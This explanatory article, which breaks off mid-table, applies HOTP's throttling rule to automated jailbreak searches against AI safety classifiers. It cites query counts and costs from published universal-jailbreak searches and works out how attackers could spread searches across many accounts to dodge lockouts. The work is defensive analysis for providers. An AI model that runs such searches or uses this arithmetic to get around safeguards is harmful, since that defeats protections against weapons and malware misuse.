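# Limiting attempts: HOTP's throttling rule as a defence against automated search for inputs that pass AI safety filters

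## What is HOTP's throttling rule, and what is an AI safety filter?

In computer security, throttling is any rule that limits how many attempts someone can make, or how fast. Cash machines keep a card after a few wrong PINs, and phones impose a wait after several wrong passcodes. Such rules matter most when the secret is short, because someone who keeps guessing will eventually find it. HOTP, the HMAC-based one-time password, is a method from 2005 for producing six-digit login codes, and it includes a carefully written throttling rule.

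Companies that run large AI models now have a similar problem. They use automated filters to stop the models from helping with malware or biological weapons, for example, and some people write programs that try one input after another until one gets through. A limit on failed attempts is an obvious defence to try. How well it carries over depends on how the two systems work.

### How HOTP makes a code

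*HOTP* (M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues, 2005) was published as RFC 4226, one of the numbered memos in which Internet engineers publish their specifications. Its status is "Informational", so it is not formally an Internet standard, although many vendors built products on it. The method adds a second proof of identity to an ordinary password. The user reads a number off a small device, the token, and types it in at login. The method had to run on very cheap hardware, including SIM cards, and the number had to be easy to copy, so *HOTP* keeps it short, with a minimum of six digits. Six digits allow only a million different codes, a weakness that the throttling rule has to cover.

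The token and the server share a secret key of at least 128 bits, different for every token, and a counter that starts at zero and goes up as the token produces codes. To make a code, the token feeds the key and the current counter value into HMAC-SHA-1, a keyed hash function. The function outputs 20 bytes that look random and that nobody can predict without the key.

Twenty bytes are far too many to type, so the token cuts them down. M'Raihi and colleagues work through an example:

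1. Take the last byte of the hash and read its lower four bits as a number from 0 to 15. In the example the last byte is 5a in hexadecimal (base 16), and its lower half, a, stands for 10.
2. Go to that position in the string, counting from 0, and take four bytes. Here they are 50 ef 7f 19.
3. Set the topmost bit to zero, since some processors would otherwise treat the number as negative. (In the example it is zero already.) In ordinary decimal notation the result is 1,357,872,921.
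4. Keep the last six digits: 872921.

That is the code on the display, and the next counter value gives a completely different one. For a sample key in the memo's test data, the counter values 0, 1, 2 and 3 produce 755224, 287082, 359152 and 969429, and knowing the first three doesn't help predict the fourth. According to the memo's security analysis, if HMAC-SHA-1 behaves like a random function, even someone who has seen an enormous number of past codes can do no better than guess.

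### How the server checks a code

The server has its own copy of the key and its own counter, so it can compute the expected code and compare it with the one submitted. If the codes match, the server accepts the login and increases its counter by one, so anyone who intercepted the code can't reuse it. A wrong code doesn't change the server's counter.

The token's counter goes up every time the user asks for a code, but the server's goes up only after a successful login, so the token's counter gets ahead of the server's if the user requests codes without logging in. M'Raihi and colleagues therefore let the server compute the next *s* codes and accept a match with any of them, where *s* is the size of the look-ahead window.

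With the sample key and both counters at zero, the user presses the button three times and types in only the third code, 359152. A server with *s* = 1 would reject it, because it checks only 755224. A server with *s* = 3 also tries 287082 and 359152, finds the match at counter value 2, and sets its counter to 3. The two counters now match again, and the next code is 969429.

A larger window makes guessing easier, because every extra code the server would accept is one more that a guesser could hit by luck. The HOTP specification therefore recommends keeping *s* as low as usability allows. It also lets the server ask for two or three codes in a row when it needs to resynchronise, because a correct sequence is much harder to guess than a single code.

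### The throttling rule

The throttling rule is in Section 7.3 of the memo. M'Raihi and colleagues acknowledge there that cutting the hash down to a few digits makes guessing feasible, so the server has to detect and stop guessing. They offer two ways to do this.

The first is lockout. The operator sets T, the maximum number of attempts the server allows at entering a valid code. After T failures, the server should lock the account and start a procedure to inform the user. RFC 4226 gives no figure for T, but recommends setting it as low as possible without significantly harming usability, and warns against combining a large T with a large look-ahead window.

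The second is a growing delay. After failed attempt number A, the server waits T × A seconds. In the HOTP specification's example, T is 5, so the server waits 5 seconds after the first failure, 10 after the second, and 5 more after each further failure.

The letter T does double duty here, which is easy to miss. In the lockout scheme T is a number of attempts. In the delay scheme it is a number of seconds. A T of 5 means five tries and then a locked account under the first scheme, while under the second it means a five-second wait after the first mistake and no final cut-off at all. (An appendix uses the letter yet again, for the time one hash computation takes, but that has nothing to do with throttling.)

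Under both schemes, the server keeps a separate tally of failures for each HOTP device, and failures from all connections count toward it. The memo requires this: "The delay or lockout schemes MUST be across login sessions". If each new connection began with a clean record, a guesser could open a hundred connections at once and get a hundred times the allowance.

In memos of this kind, the capitalised word MUST marks an absolute requirement, while RECOMMENDED lets an operator with good reasons do something else. Having an attempt limit is only recommended, but a server that has one must count attempts across sessions. The memo does not specify when the count should reset to zero, so an operator has to decide that before applying the rule.

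### What a safety filter does

A safety classifier, or safety filter, is an AI model that checks the requests and outputs of another AI model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, describes classifiers as "smaller automated AI systems" that detect potentially harmful requests or outputs during a conversation. When a classifier classifies a request or output as harmful, it flags it, and the system normally blocks the answer.

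In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish an input classifier, which reads only the request, from an output classifier, which reads only the answer. They prefer an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then reads the answer piece by piece as the main model writes it. It reads the answer together with the request because an answer can look harmless without it.

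Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computation, so developers often put a smaller one in front. In the design of Cunningham and colleagues, a light first stage screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger second stage. The first stage can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a closer check rather than a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A fast model determines whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the content with a list of threats and blocks the high-risk cases. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the main model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through while another check runs.

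The classifier usually computes how likely the content is to be harmful and flags it if that likelihood is above a threshold the developer picks. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

A false positive is a flag on a harmless request, which Anthropic describes as "genuinely benign prompts being blocked". Some false positives are mistakes, but the developer knowingly accepts others. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably fine, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin", and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin can block ordinary debugging, even though Anthropic lists it among the benign uses that the cybersecurity classifier is not meant to stop.

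Even people find it hard to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request about that work and a request about poisoning someone could share most of their vocabulary. To teach a classifier the difference, Anthropic writes rules for what to block and allow, then trains the classifier on examples produced from those rules. When the filter blocked too many harmless biology questions, Anthropic added more exceptions to the rules and retrained the classifier.

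Classifiers are also only one layer of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places them between the main model's trained refusals and a later, offline search for misuse. A harmful request can therefore fail even if no classifier flags it, because the main model may refuse it.

### What the user sees

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, when a safety filter flags a request to a Fable model, the system usually runs it again on a less capable Claude model. It shows a notice about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If users have turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger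 a flag.

Software that calls the model directly can detect when a request has been flagged. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request produces a normal response, not an error, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The response usually also names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", but it doesn't include the classifier's underlying score.

In OpenAI's products, an answer may stall while an extra check runs, and then either continue or fail to appear, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. In an earlier version of this help page, the message for an answer that fails to appear is "This content can't be shown". Both versions say that a notice about extra checks does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation of its rules. The earlier version adds that after a high volume of requests that look risky,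 the extra checks can run temporarily on every request from the account, whatever its subject, and that new risky requests extend this period.

### Jailbreaks, and why people search for them by program

A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful request past an AI system's safeguards. Those safeguards include the main model's own refusals and the classifiers, and writers do not always say which they mean. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, cover only the main model, with the classifiers switched off. In normal use of a product, a jailbreak has to get past both.

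Jailbreaks also vary widely in how much they unlock. Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it unlocks one specific behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a wide range of harmful ones. Others define universal jailbreaks somewhat differently. Cunningham and colleagues require a strategy to work consistently on a majority of the test questions in a given field, such as chemical weapons. OpenAI requires it to work for many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each.

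Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI's reasoning about cyberattacks shows why. Serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each exchange, the effort required would rise steeply and the model's work would be worse. A universal jailbreak works throughout the attack, so it can be worth a long search.

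An automated search is a program that sends many variants of an input to a classifier and uses the verdicts to find one that the classifier does not flag. Developers run such searches on their own systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after the company strengthened the safeguards. Outsiders also automate their searches. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts found universal jailbreaks for one of their intermediate designs, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

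Like a HOTP server, an AI filter is a verifier, a system that takes in an attempt from someone it has no reason to trust and gives what is in effect a yes-or-no answer. Attempts are cheap because a program can produce six-digit codes or pieces of text in bulk, although Anthropic charges for refused requests in some categories, including biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts. An attacker can fail many times as long as one attempt gets through. OpenAI scores its adaptive jailbreak tests on the same principle, passing a model only if it withstands all *n* attempts in the test's budget. M'Raihi and colleagues had the server count failures and act on the count. An AI company also has something to count, because it has a record of every flag its classifiers raise.

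## Why does a limit on attempts protect a six-digit code?

Without a limit on attempts, an attacker can guess a six-digit code within days. In *6 digit OTP for Two Factor Auth (2FA) is brute-forceable*, Plant considers an attacker who already has someone's password and can submit ten codes per second. The codes come from TOTP, a variant of HOTP that uses the time instead of a counter and shows a new code every 30 seconds. A single guess fails with probability 999,999 in 1,000,000, so the chance that N guesses all fail is that number raised to the power N, which drops to 10% after about 2.3 million guesses. At ten guesses per second, the attacker has a 90% chance of getting in within 2.67 days.

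Changing the code barely slows the search. If the code stayed the same, the attacker could rule out each wrong number and would have a 90% chance of success in 1.04 days. When the code changes, ruling out numbers no longer helps, but each guess still has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so making codes expire sooner does not help. Plant tried the search on a test installation, at about 20 guesses per second, and found a valid code in under eight hours.

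So the protection has to come from reducing the number of guesses.

### The chance of a lucky guess

M'Raihi and colleagues put the attacker's chance of success into one formula:

Sec = sv / 10^Digit

Sec is the probability that the attacker gets in, *s* is the size of the look-ahead window, *v* is the number of codes the attacker can submit, and Digit is the number of digits in a code.

With a window of one, the server accepts only one of the 10^6 possible codes, so a single guess has a 1 in 10^6 chance of being right. With a window of *s*, it accepts any of *s* codes, and the chance rises to *s* in 10^6. A wrong guess doesn't advance the server's counter, so the same *s* codes remain valid for the next attempt. An attacker who never repeats a guess therefore adds *s* in 10^6 to the overall chance of success with each attempt, and after *v* attempts that chance is *sv* in 10^6.

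This slightly overstates the risk, because two codes in the window may be the same. The exact chance is 1 − (1 − v/10^6)^s, but the difference is negligible when v and s are small.

With a six-digit code, a window of 10 and a lockout after 10 attempts, *sv* is 100, so an attacker's chance of guessing a valid code is 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000. With a window of one and the same lockout, the chance would fall to 1 in 100,000.

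The formula also lets an operator trade one setting against another. Doubling the window raises the risk as much as doubling the number of attempts, while each extra digit cuts it by a factor of ten. An eight-digit code with a window of 10 is safer than a six-digit code with a window of one, so an operator who makes users type two more digits can allow a larger window or more attempts. Using letters also lowers the risk, since six characters from an alphabet of 32 letters and digits give slightly more than a billion codes. M'Raihi and colleagues also describe removing *s* from the formula by having the user's device send its counter value with the code, so that the server has only one code to check.

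### How much time the growing delay costs

Lockout puts a ceiling on *v*, while the growing delay makes each further guess more expensive than the last. After *n* failures, the separate waits of T, 2T, 3T seconds and so on add up to

T × (1 + 2 + … + n) = T × n(n + 1)/2

With the T of 5 seconds from the HOTP specification, the waits and the attacker's chances come out as follows.

| Failures | Total wait | Chance of success, window of 1 | Chance of success, window of 10 |
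|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 minutes 35 seconds | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 7 hours | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 1% | about 10% |

An attacker's chance of success grows in proportion to the number of guesses, but the total wait grows with the square of that number, so ten times the chance takes about a hundred times as long. A flat wait of five seconds after every failure would be far weaker, since 10,000 failures would then take only 14 hours. Under the increasing wait, a user who mistypes twice waits 15 seconds in total.

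Some designs go further and double the wait after each failure. Florêncio, Herley and Coskun calculate in *Do Strong Web Passwords Accomplish Anything?* that a wait that starts at one second and doubles with each failure passes a year after 25 failures. Plant also favours doubling, and added it to a widely available login package for websites written in Python. But 20 failures, whoever makes them, produce a wait of 12 days, which could also lock out the account's owner.

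### Why no attack does better than guessing

The calculation so far assumes that an attacker can do no better than guess, even with a record of the user's old codes. M'Raihi and colleagues prove this assumption in the memo's Appendix A.

They start with a very generous picture of the attacker, who knows everything about the system except the key. The attacker can get the user to produce codes as often as they like and can submit *v* guesses to the server. To win, they must get the server to accept a code for a counter value that the user has not yet used. (Otherwise they could win by copying a code they had just seen.)

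The proof then replaces HMAC-SHA-1 with an imaginary table that lists an independent random output for every counter value. Because the entries are independent, old codes don't help an attacker predict new ones. The attacker can exploit only a small unevenness in how HOTP shortens the output. Before the final step, the server has a number between 0 and 2,147,483,647, a range that does not divide evenly into a million codes. Each code from 000000 to 483647 can come from 2,148 different numbers, and each of the rest from only 2,147. An attacker who guesses only the lower codes therefore has a chance of 1.00024 in a million per guess, instead of exactly 1 in a million. M'Raihi and colleagues prove that no strategy against the table can beat this.

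The last step is to show that real HOTP is about as hard to attack as the table. Cryptographers assume that nobody without the key can distinguish the outputs of HMAC-SHA-1 from random ones. If an attack worked noticeably better against real HOTP than against the table, it could be used to tell the two apart, and the assumption would be false. For an attacker who can run 2^60 steps of computation and has seen 2^40 of the user's codes, both far more than a real attacker is likely to manage, the memo puts the extra chance of success at no more than about 2^−78, or one in 300 billion trillion.

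The proof depends on its assumption about HMAC-SHA-1. The memo came out the same year researchers announced a faster way to find collisions in SHA-1, meaning two inputs with the same hash. M'Raihi and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect HOTP, because HMAC mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an attacker can't search for useful collisions on their own computer, and because forging a code is a different problem from finding a collision. The proof doesn't cover attackers who trick the user into handing over a fresh code, and a limit on guesses doesn't stop them.

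A failed guess barely improves the attacker's chance on the next one, which is important for throttling. After ten wrong guesses at a window of one, 999,990 codes remain, so the eleventh guess has a chance of 1 in 999,990 instead of 1 in 1,000,000. Once the user logs in, the counter advances and the attacker loses that gain.

### Guessing across many accounts

The reasoning above applies to attacks on a single account. An attacker who doesn't care whose account they break into can make a few guesses at each of many accounts and never face a long delay.

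Suppose an attacker has the passwords to a million accounts and makes ten guesses at the code for each. With a window of 10, the chance of getting into any one account is still 1 in 10,000, but the attacker should expect to get into 100 of them (or 10 with a window of one). These break-ins happen even though the limit works as designed on every account.

The weakness is older than HOTP's use in phone apps and also applies to ordinary passwords. *Bicycle Attacks Considered Harmful* (2020), a paper on leaked password lengths, credits Pinkas and Sander with observing that an attacker with many usernames can avoid lockouts by alternating between accounts.

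Florêncio and colleagues compare attacks on one account and on many, for a bank that uses six-digit PINs and locks an account for 24 hours after three failures. An attacker who targets one customer continuously for ten years can try only about 1% of the PINs. But if the bank has ten million customers, about ten of them will share any given PIN. One guess at each account should then produce about ten break-ins, and every other account will show a single failure, which looks like a typing mistake. Ten million guesses at ten accounts would yield about the same number of break-ins, but the bank would easily notice and stop them.

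To counter this, they suggest making the account names hard to list. If only one in a hundred possible names belongs to a real customer, and the attacker can't tell which, a break-in takes 100 million attempts on average instead of one million. This works for a bank that assigns long account numbers, but is less useful for an email provider, where account names are easy to guess.

In a recent case that fits this pattern, the password manager company Dashlane (2026) reported that outside attackers began guessing its users' two-factor codes on 31 May 2026. The company's controls automatically locked the accounts under attack, but the attackers still downloaded the encrypted password vaults of fewer than 20 users. The codes had six digits, according to Cyber Security News' *Dashlane Details How Hackers Managed to Download Encrypted Password Vaults* (2026). By the formula, 20 successes take about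 20 million guesses if one code is valid at a time, and fewer if the server accepts several. The number of targeted users is unknown (The Hacker News, 2026), so we can't tell whether the attackers tried a huge number of accounts under a tight limit or a smaller number under a loose one.

### When the count is in the wrong place

A limit can also fail on a single account if the server counts failures separately for each login session. HOTP's rule requires the server to count them across all sessions, but in 2024 the security company Oasis Security found that Microsoft's login system didn't do this.

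The company called the flaw AuthQuake. SecurityWeek notes that an attacker first needed the victim's username and password, which left only the six-digit code to guess. Hason (2025), in *Oasis Security Research Team Discovers Microsoft Azure MFA Bypass*, explains that Microsoft allowed ten failures per session but let the researchers open new sessions rapidly and guess in many at once. Each code also stayed valid for about three minutes, instead of the usual 30 seconds. At the rate the researchers could achieve, they had a 3% chance of guessing a given code while it was valid. Hason calculates that an attacker would pass a 50% chance of success after 24 of these three-minute periods, or about 70 minutes.

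The arithmetic is right. A 3% chance of guessing a six-digit code in three minutes requires about 30,000 guesses, which takes at least 3,000 sessions of ten guesses each. The chance that 24 of these three-minute rounds all fail is 0.97^24, or 48%, so the attacker has a 52% chance of getting in within 72 minutes.

If anything, the figure understates how weak Microsoft's old system was, because it counts only one valid code at a time. If a new code appears every 30 seconds and each lasts three minutes, about six are valid at any moment. Hason mentions the extra codes but leaves them out of the calculation. With six valid codes, the same rate of guessing would reach a 50% chance of success in about 12 minutes. If Microsoft had instead allowed ten failures for the whole account, the chance under the formula would have been 60 in a million, or 0.006%.

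The account's owner received no warning during the researchers' tests. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 24 June 2024. It put in a temporary fix on 4 July and a permanent one on 9 October. The details of the permanent fix are confidential, but Hason says a much stricter limit now starts after a number of failures and lasts about half a day.

Other companies have had similar weaknesses. Van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2026), in *Domijn*, tested ten popular companies that sell Dutch domain names, using accounts the researchers had opened. They submitted 100 codes in quick succession and then checked whether the correct code still worked. Five companies showed no sign of a limit. Three limited guesses only by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, so the researchers could log in by switching to another address. Only two limited guesses by account,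 as the HOTP specification requires.

van Hove and colleagues estimate that with three codes valid at once and 100 guesses per second, an attacker would have a 55% chance of success within an hour. Their inputs actually give 66%: that is 360,000 guesses, each with three chances in a million.

Some developers still leave out the limit. On 2 December 2026, Drupal's *E-mail OTP Login* (2026), a security advisory about an add-on for the Drupal website software, warned that the add-on did not sufficiently restrict guesses at its login codes. Drupal rated the flaw critical. The add-on uses an emailed code in place of a password, so an attacker needed only the victim's email address.

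### How many failures to allow

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies a number for the limit, which the HOTP specification does not. The number appears in SP 800-63B-4, the current edition of NIST's rules for login systems and part of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows at most 100 consecutive failures for each login device or method on an account. After that, the server must disable that device or method, and the user has to register it again.

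For a six-digit code with a window of one, 100 guesses give a 1 in 10,000 chance of a correct guess, the same as 10 guesses with a window of 10. NIST says it chose 100 to balance that risk against the trouble of recovering a disabled account. This is a maximum, and agencies can set a lower limit.

NIST also says that the server should disregard earlier failures after a successful login. This is convenient for people who sometimes mistype, but it means that the cap applies to consecutive failures, not total failures over the life of the account. If the owner logs in once a day, an attacker could make 99 guesses between logins without reaching the cap. Over a year that comes to about 36,000 guesses and a 3.5% chance of success, even with a window of one. An operator can catch this by comparing the number of failed logins with the number of successful ones, as Florêncio and colleagues suggest.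 A ratio of 99 to 1 would stand out immediately.

NIST requires a limit on attempts only for codes shorter than 64 bits, and a six-digit code has about 20 bits. At 100 guesses per second, trying every 64-bit code would take nearly six billion years, so a limit would add very little protection to a code of that length.

### The five conditions

The protection of a six-digit code rests on five conditions, and a limit on attempts can fail if any of them is missing.

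1. **A small space of known size.** Having only a million codes is a weakness, but the operator knows the number exactly and can choose a limit to match. The codes also have to be evenly random, which is not true of numbers that people pick themselves. *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* (2020) found that ten well-chosen guesses, the most an iPhone allows, would open 6.5% of phones with six-digit PINs. Against random codes, ten guesses would succeed 0.001% of the time.

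2. **Failures that teach the guesser almost nothing.** The server only accepts or rejects a code. If it also reported which digits were correct, an attacker could try 000000, 111111 and so on up to 888888, work out the whole code from the replies, and enter it on the tenth attempt. A lockout after ten failures would then be useless.

3. **A count attached to the thing under attack.** An attacker can easily get a new session or a new IP address, but someone who wants one particular person's account can't exchange it for another. That makes the account the right place to keep the count, as long as the attacker isn't equally happy with any account.

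4. **A single verifier.** Every guess has to go through the server that keeps the count. Passwords show what happens otherwise. If someone steals a file of scrambled passwords, they can test guesses on their own computer, where no limit applies, and NIST therefore requires operators to store passwords in a form that makes each guess expensive. With HOTP, an attacker who has only seen old codes would have to search for a key of at least 128 bits. But the server holds a copy of every key, so an attacker who steals the keys doesn't need to guess at all.

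5. **A code that expires after use.** HOTP's counter takes care of this, while time-based codes need a separate check. *Analyzing Multi-Factor Authentication Through Cryptographic Security Properties* (2026) describes a test in which researchers submitted one time-based code in ten login sessions at once. Without the check all ten succeeded, and with it only one did. A lucky guess is therefore good for a single login, although at Dashlane a single success was enough for the attackers to register a device of their own.

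## What would the rule do to an automated search against a safety filter?

The effect of HOTP's rule on a search depends on how many failed attempts the search needs. The best public figures for that number come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI companies' safeguards by trying to break them.

### How long the searches are

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported two fully automated searches that each produced a universal jailbreak. The search against Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330, or a twentieth of a cent per query. The one against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210, or about a fortieth of a cent per query. People had previously spent over 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system, and only one of their attacks fully succeeded.

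The two prices don't include labour. AISI needed months to develop the search program, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. For most people, that work is a bigger obstacle than a bill of $330. But the work only has to be done once, and after that each new search costs little more than its queries.

AISI's accounts were also exempt from bans, though it says repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. The figures therefore describe the classifiers without any limit on attempts, so they are a good starting point for calculating the effect of a limit. They may be out of date, because both companies have added countermeasures against this kind of search.

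Expert testers sometimes find a jailbreak much faster. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

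Results for later models are similar. CNAS reports that AISI took hours to find a jailbreak for single exchanges with Anthropic's Fable 5 and days to extend it to longer tasks. OpenAI says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours, and expected more testing to find similar ones.

The time needed to jailbreak a model varies a lot by model and subject. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that some models went from resisting jailbreaks for 10 minutes to resisting them for 7 hours in half a year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes.

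These times probably understate how long an outsider would need, because OpenAI gave AISI information for the GPT-5.6 tests that real attackers don't have: the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that checks suspicious content, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. The automated searches of February 2026 are closer to an outsider's in this respect, because they used only whether the system had blocked an input.

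### The rule on a single account

To apply the rule, we need the number of failures. For this calculation, we assume that the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries, or 330,000. We should check later how much the result depends on this assumption.

With the example of T = 5 seconds from M'Raihi and colleagues, the growing delay adds up to

5 × (330,000 × 330,001) / 2 ≈ 272 billion seconds

or about 8,600 years. The wait after the last flag alone would be 19 days. For the GPT-5 search, the same assumption gives 400,000 flags and a total of about 12,700 years.

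The total wait depends on the square of the number of flags, so it falls quickly if the classifier flags a smaller share of queries. But the share would have to be very low for the search to be practical. The wait would be about 345 years if the classifier flagged one query in ten, and three and a half years if it flagged one in a hundred.

Lockout ends the search much sooner. If the filter flags half the queries, an account reaches 10 flags after about 20 queries, which cost about a cent in total. Even a limit of 100 flags, NIST's maximum for login codes, would stop the account after about 200 queries, or 0.03% of the search.

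The rule's effect depends on the count of failed attempts never returning to zero. NIST's reset after a successful login makes sense because a correct code is evidence that the right person is logging in. The nearest equivalent for a safety filter is a request that the classifier doesn't flag, which is evidence of very little because anyone can send a harmless request.

Resetting the count after every unflagged query would greatly weaken the rule. Suppose the flags fall at random on half the queries. With the reset, the waits average five seconds per query, and one account could finish the search in 38 days, compared with 8,600 years without it. A lockout after 10 consecutive flags would take effect about once every 2,000 queries, while one after 10 flags in total would take effect about once every 20. A lockout that required 100 flags in a row would almost never happen. An operator who copies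 the rule from a login system therefore has to drop the reset, or at least make flags expire with time instead of with the next unflagged query.

### Splitting the search between accounts

Someone searching for a jailbreak can switch freely between accounts, because every account gives access to the same filter. Anything they learn on one account is also useful on the next.

Suppose the searcher divides the 330,000 flags evenly among a hundred accounts, so that each gets 3,300. The waits on different accounts can run at the same time, so the search takes only as long as the waits on one account. That cuts the time by a factor of about 10,000, from 8,600 years to 315 days.

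The table compares this with a temporary lockout, which blocks an account for 24 hours after 10 flags.

| Accounts | Flags per account | Growing delay, T = 5 seconds | Lockout for a day after every 10 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330,000 | 8,600 years | 90 years |
| 10 | 33,000 | 86 years | 9 years |
| 100 | 3,300 | 315 days | 330 days |
| 1,000 | 330 | 3 days | 33 days |
| 10,000 | 33 | 47 minutes | 3 days |

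The growing delay looks far stronger on a single account, but the two rules are about equal at 100 accounts, and beyond that the daily lockout is better. Using ten times as many accounts cuts the search time by a factor of about 100 under the growing delay, but only 10 under the daily lockout. This is because the growing delay becomes long only after many failures on one account, and splitting the search across accounts keeps each run of failures short.

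With enough accounts, the delay may not slow the search at all. At one query per second, 660,000 queries take 7.6 days even without a limit. A search that has to send its queries one after another can use other accounts while the first one waits, and with 1,000 accounts, one would nearly always be ready.

A searcher could offset a longer delay with a proportionally smaller increase in accounts. Raising T from five seconds to a minute would make every time in the growing-delay column 12 times longer. But a searcher could get back to the original time with about three and a half times as many accounts, because the wait depends on the square of the number of flags per account.

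If the wait starts at one second and doubles after each flag, 10 flags lead to 17 minutes of waiting in total, 20 flags to 12 days, and 33 flags to about 270 years. In practice, this locks an account out around the twentieth flag. To finish in 12 days, the searcher would need 16,500 accounts.

Under a permanent lockout, waiting doesn't reduce the number of accounts a search needs. If each account is locked after 10 flags, the search against Anthropic's classifiers uses up 33,000 accounts. At 100 flags per account, it uses up 3,300. For the GPT-5 search, the numbers would be 40,000 and 4,000. The number of accounts falls in direct proportion to the share of queries flagged, so if the classifier flagged one query in ten, the search against Anthropic's classifiers would use up 6,600 accounts at the 10-flag limit.

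### The price of an account

Without a limit, a searcher pays for queries. With a permanent lockout, the main expense is accounts. If the search draws F flags, each account survives L of them, and a new account costs *a* dollars, then

total cost = cost of the queries + (F / L) × *a*

An account with a limit of 10 flags allows about 20 queries, which cost one cent in total. If an account costs more than a cent, the searcher spends more on accounts than on queries. At a limit of 100 flags, the break-even price is ten cents.

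The next table shows how much accounts would add to the $330 bill. The account prices are only illustrations. The figures for the growing delay are for a searcher who wants to finish within a week, which takes about 670 accounts.

| Price of one account | Lockout after 10 flags | Lockout after 100 flags | Growing delay, finished in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $330 | $33 | $7 |
| $1 | $33,000 | $3,300 | $670 |
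| $10 | $330,000 | $33,000 | $6,700 |

If each account costs a dollar, the stricter lockout makes the search about a hundred times more expensive, while the growing delay only about triples the cost. A more patient searcher could spend even less against the delay, since about 325 accounts would be enough to finish in a month and 93 in a year. So of the two schemes in the HOTP specification, lockout works better for a filter, at least against someone who can open many accounts.

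The rule effectively charges the searcher for every flag. If an account costs $1 and survives 10 flags, each flag costs ten cents, which is 200 times the price of a query. The provider can raise this charge by lowering the limit or by making accounts more expensive. Lowering the limit has a ceiling, since even a lockout after a single flag would require no more than 330,000 accounts. Making accounts more expensive has no such ceiling, but what the searcher actually pays also depends on how well the provider can recognise one person behind several accounts.

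Some attackers may avoid the sign-up price by using stolen accounts. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes attackers who take over trusted users' accounts, as well as people who divide a harmful project into permitted steps across sessions and accounts. A stolen account still costs something, but the provider has much less control over that cost than over the sign-up price.

Whether $33,000 is a serious obstacle depends on who is searching. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 ranges from moderately skilled individuals with few resources to mid-tier nation states. That price would probably deter such an individual but not a state. AISI notes that Anthropic also designed its classifier system to resist weaker attackers, with less skill and smaller query budgets, who would struggle to build such a search in the first place.

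### How fast the lockout has to be

The figures above assume that the lockout happens at once, as it does on a HOTP server. AI companies already suspend and ban accounts, but the process can involve more than counting flags. When an account reaches certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may give it a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to the most sensitive capabilities, suspend it or ban it. OpenAI doesn't say how many flags trigger any of these steps, but it does say the thresholds differ between products.

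There are good reasons to look more closely before banning a customer, but a slow decision gives a program plenty of time to search. Suppose a ban arrives a day after the account starts searching. At one query per second, the account will have made 86,400 queries, and eight such accounts in succession could complete the search. If each account were locked immediately after 10 flags, the search would take 33,000 accounts.

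The operator can avoid this by having the server pause an account automatically after a set number of flags and having a person decide later whether to close it. OpenAI does something less drastic with GPT-6 Astra, which refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests on accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk. This leaves the account usable for other work, but it limits a search less than a pause would, since the searcher can keep sending queries.

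### Searches that finish within the limit

A search that needs only a few hundred attempts is much harder for the rule to stop. AISI's expert tests are the obvious examples, but their published results are in hours, so we have to estimate the number of attempts. CNAS reports that in another test, Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours, or roughly two per minute. If AISI's experts worked at that pace and the classifier flagged half of their attempts, the rule would have the following effect.

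| Time to find the jailbreak | Attempts | Flags | Growing delay on one account | Accounts used up at 10 flags each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 | 10 | 4 minutes 35 seconds | 1 |
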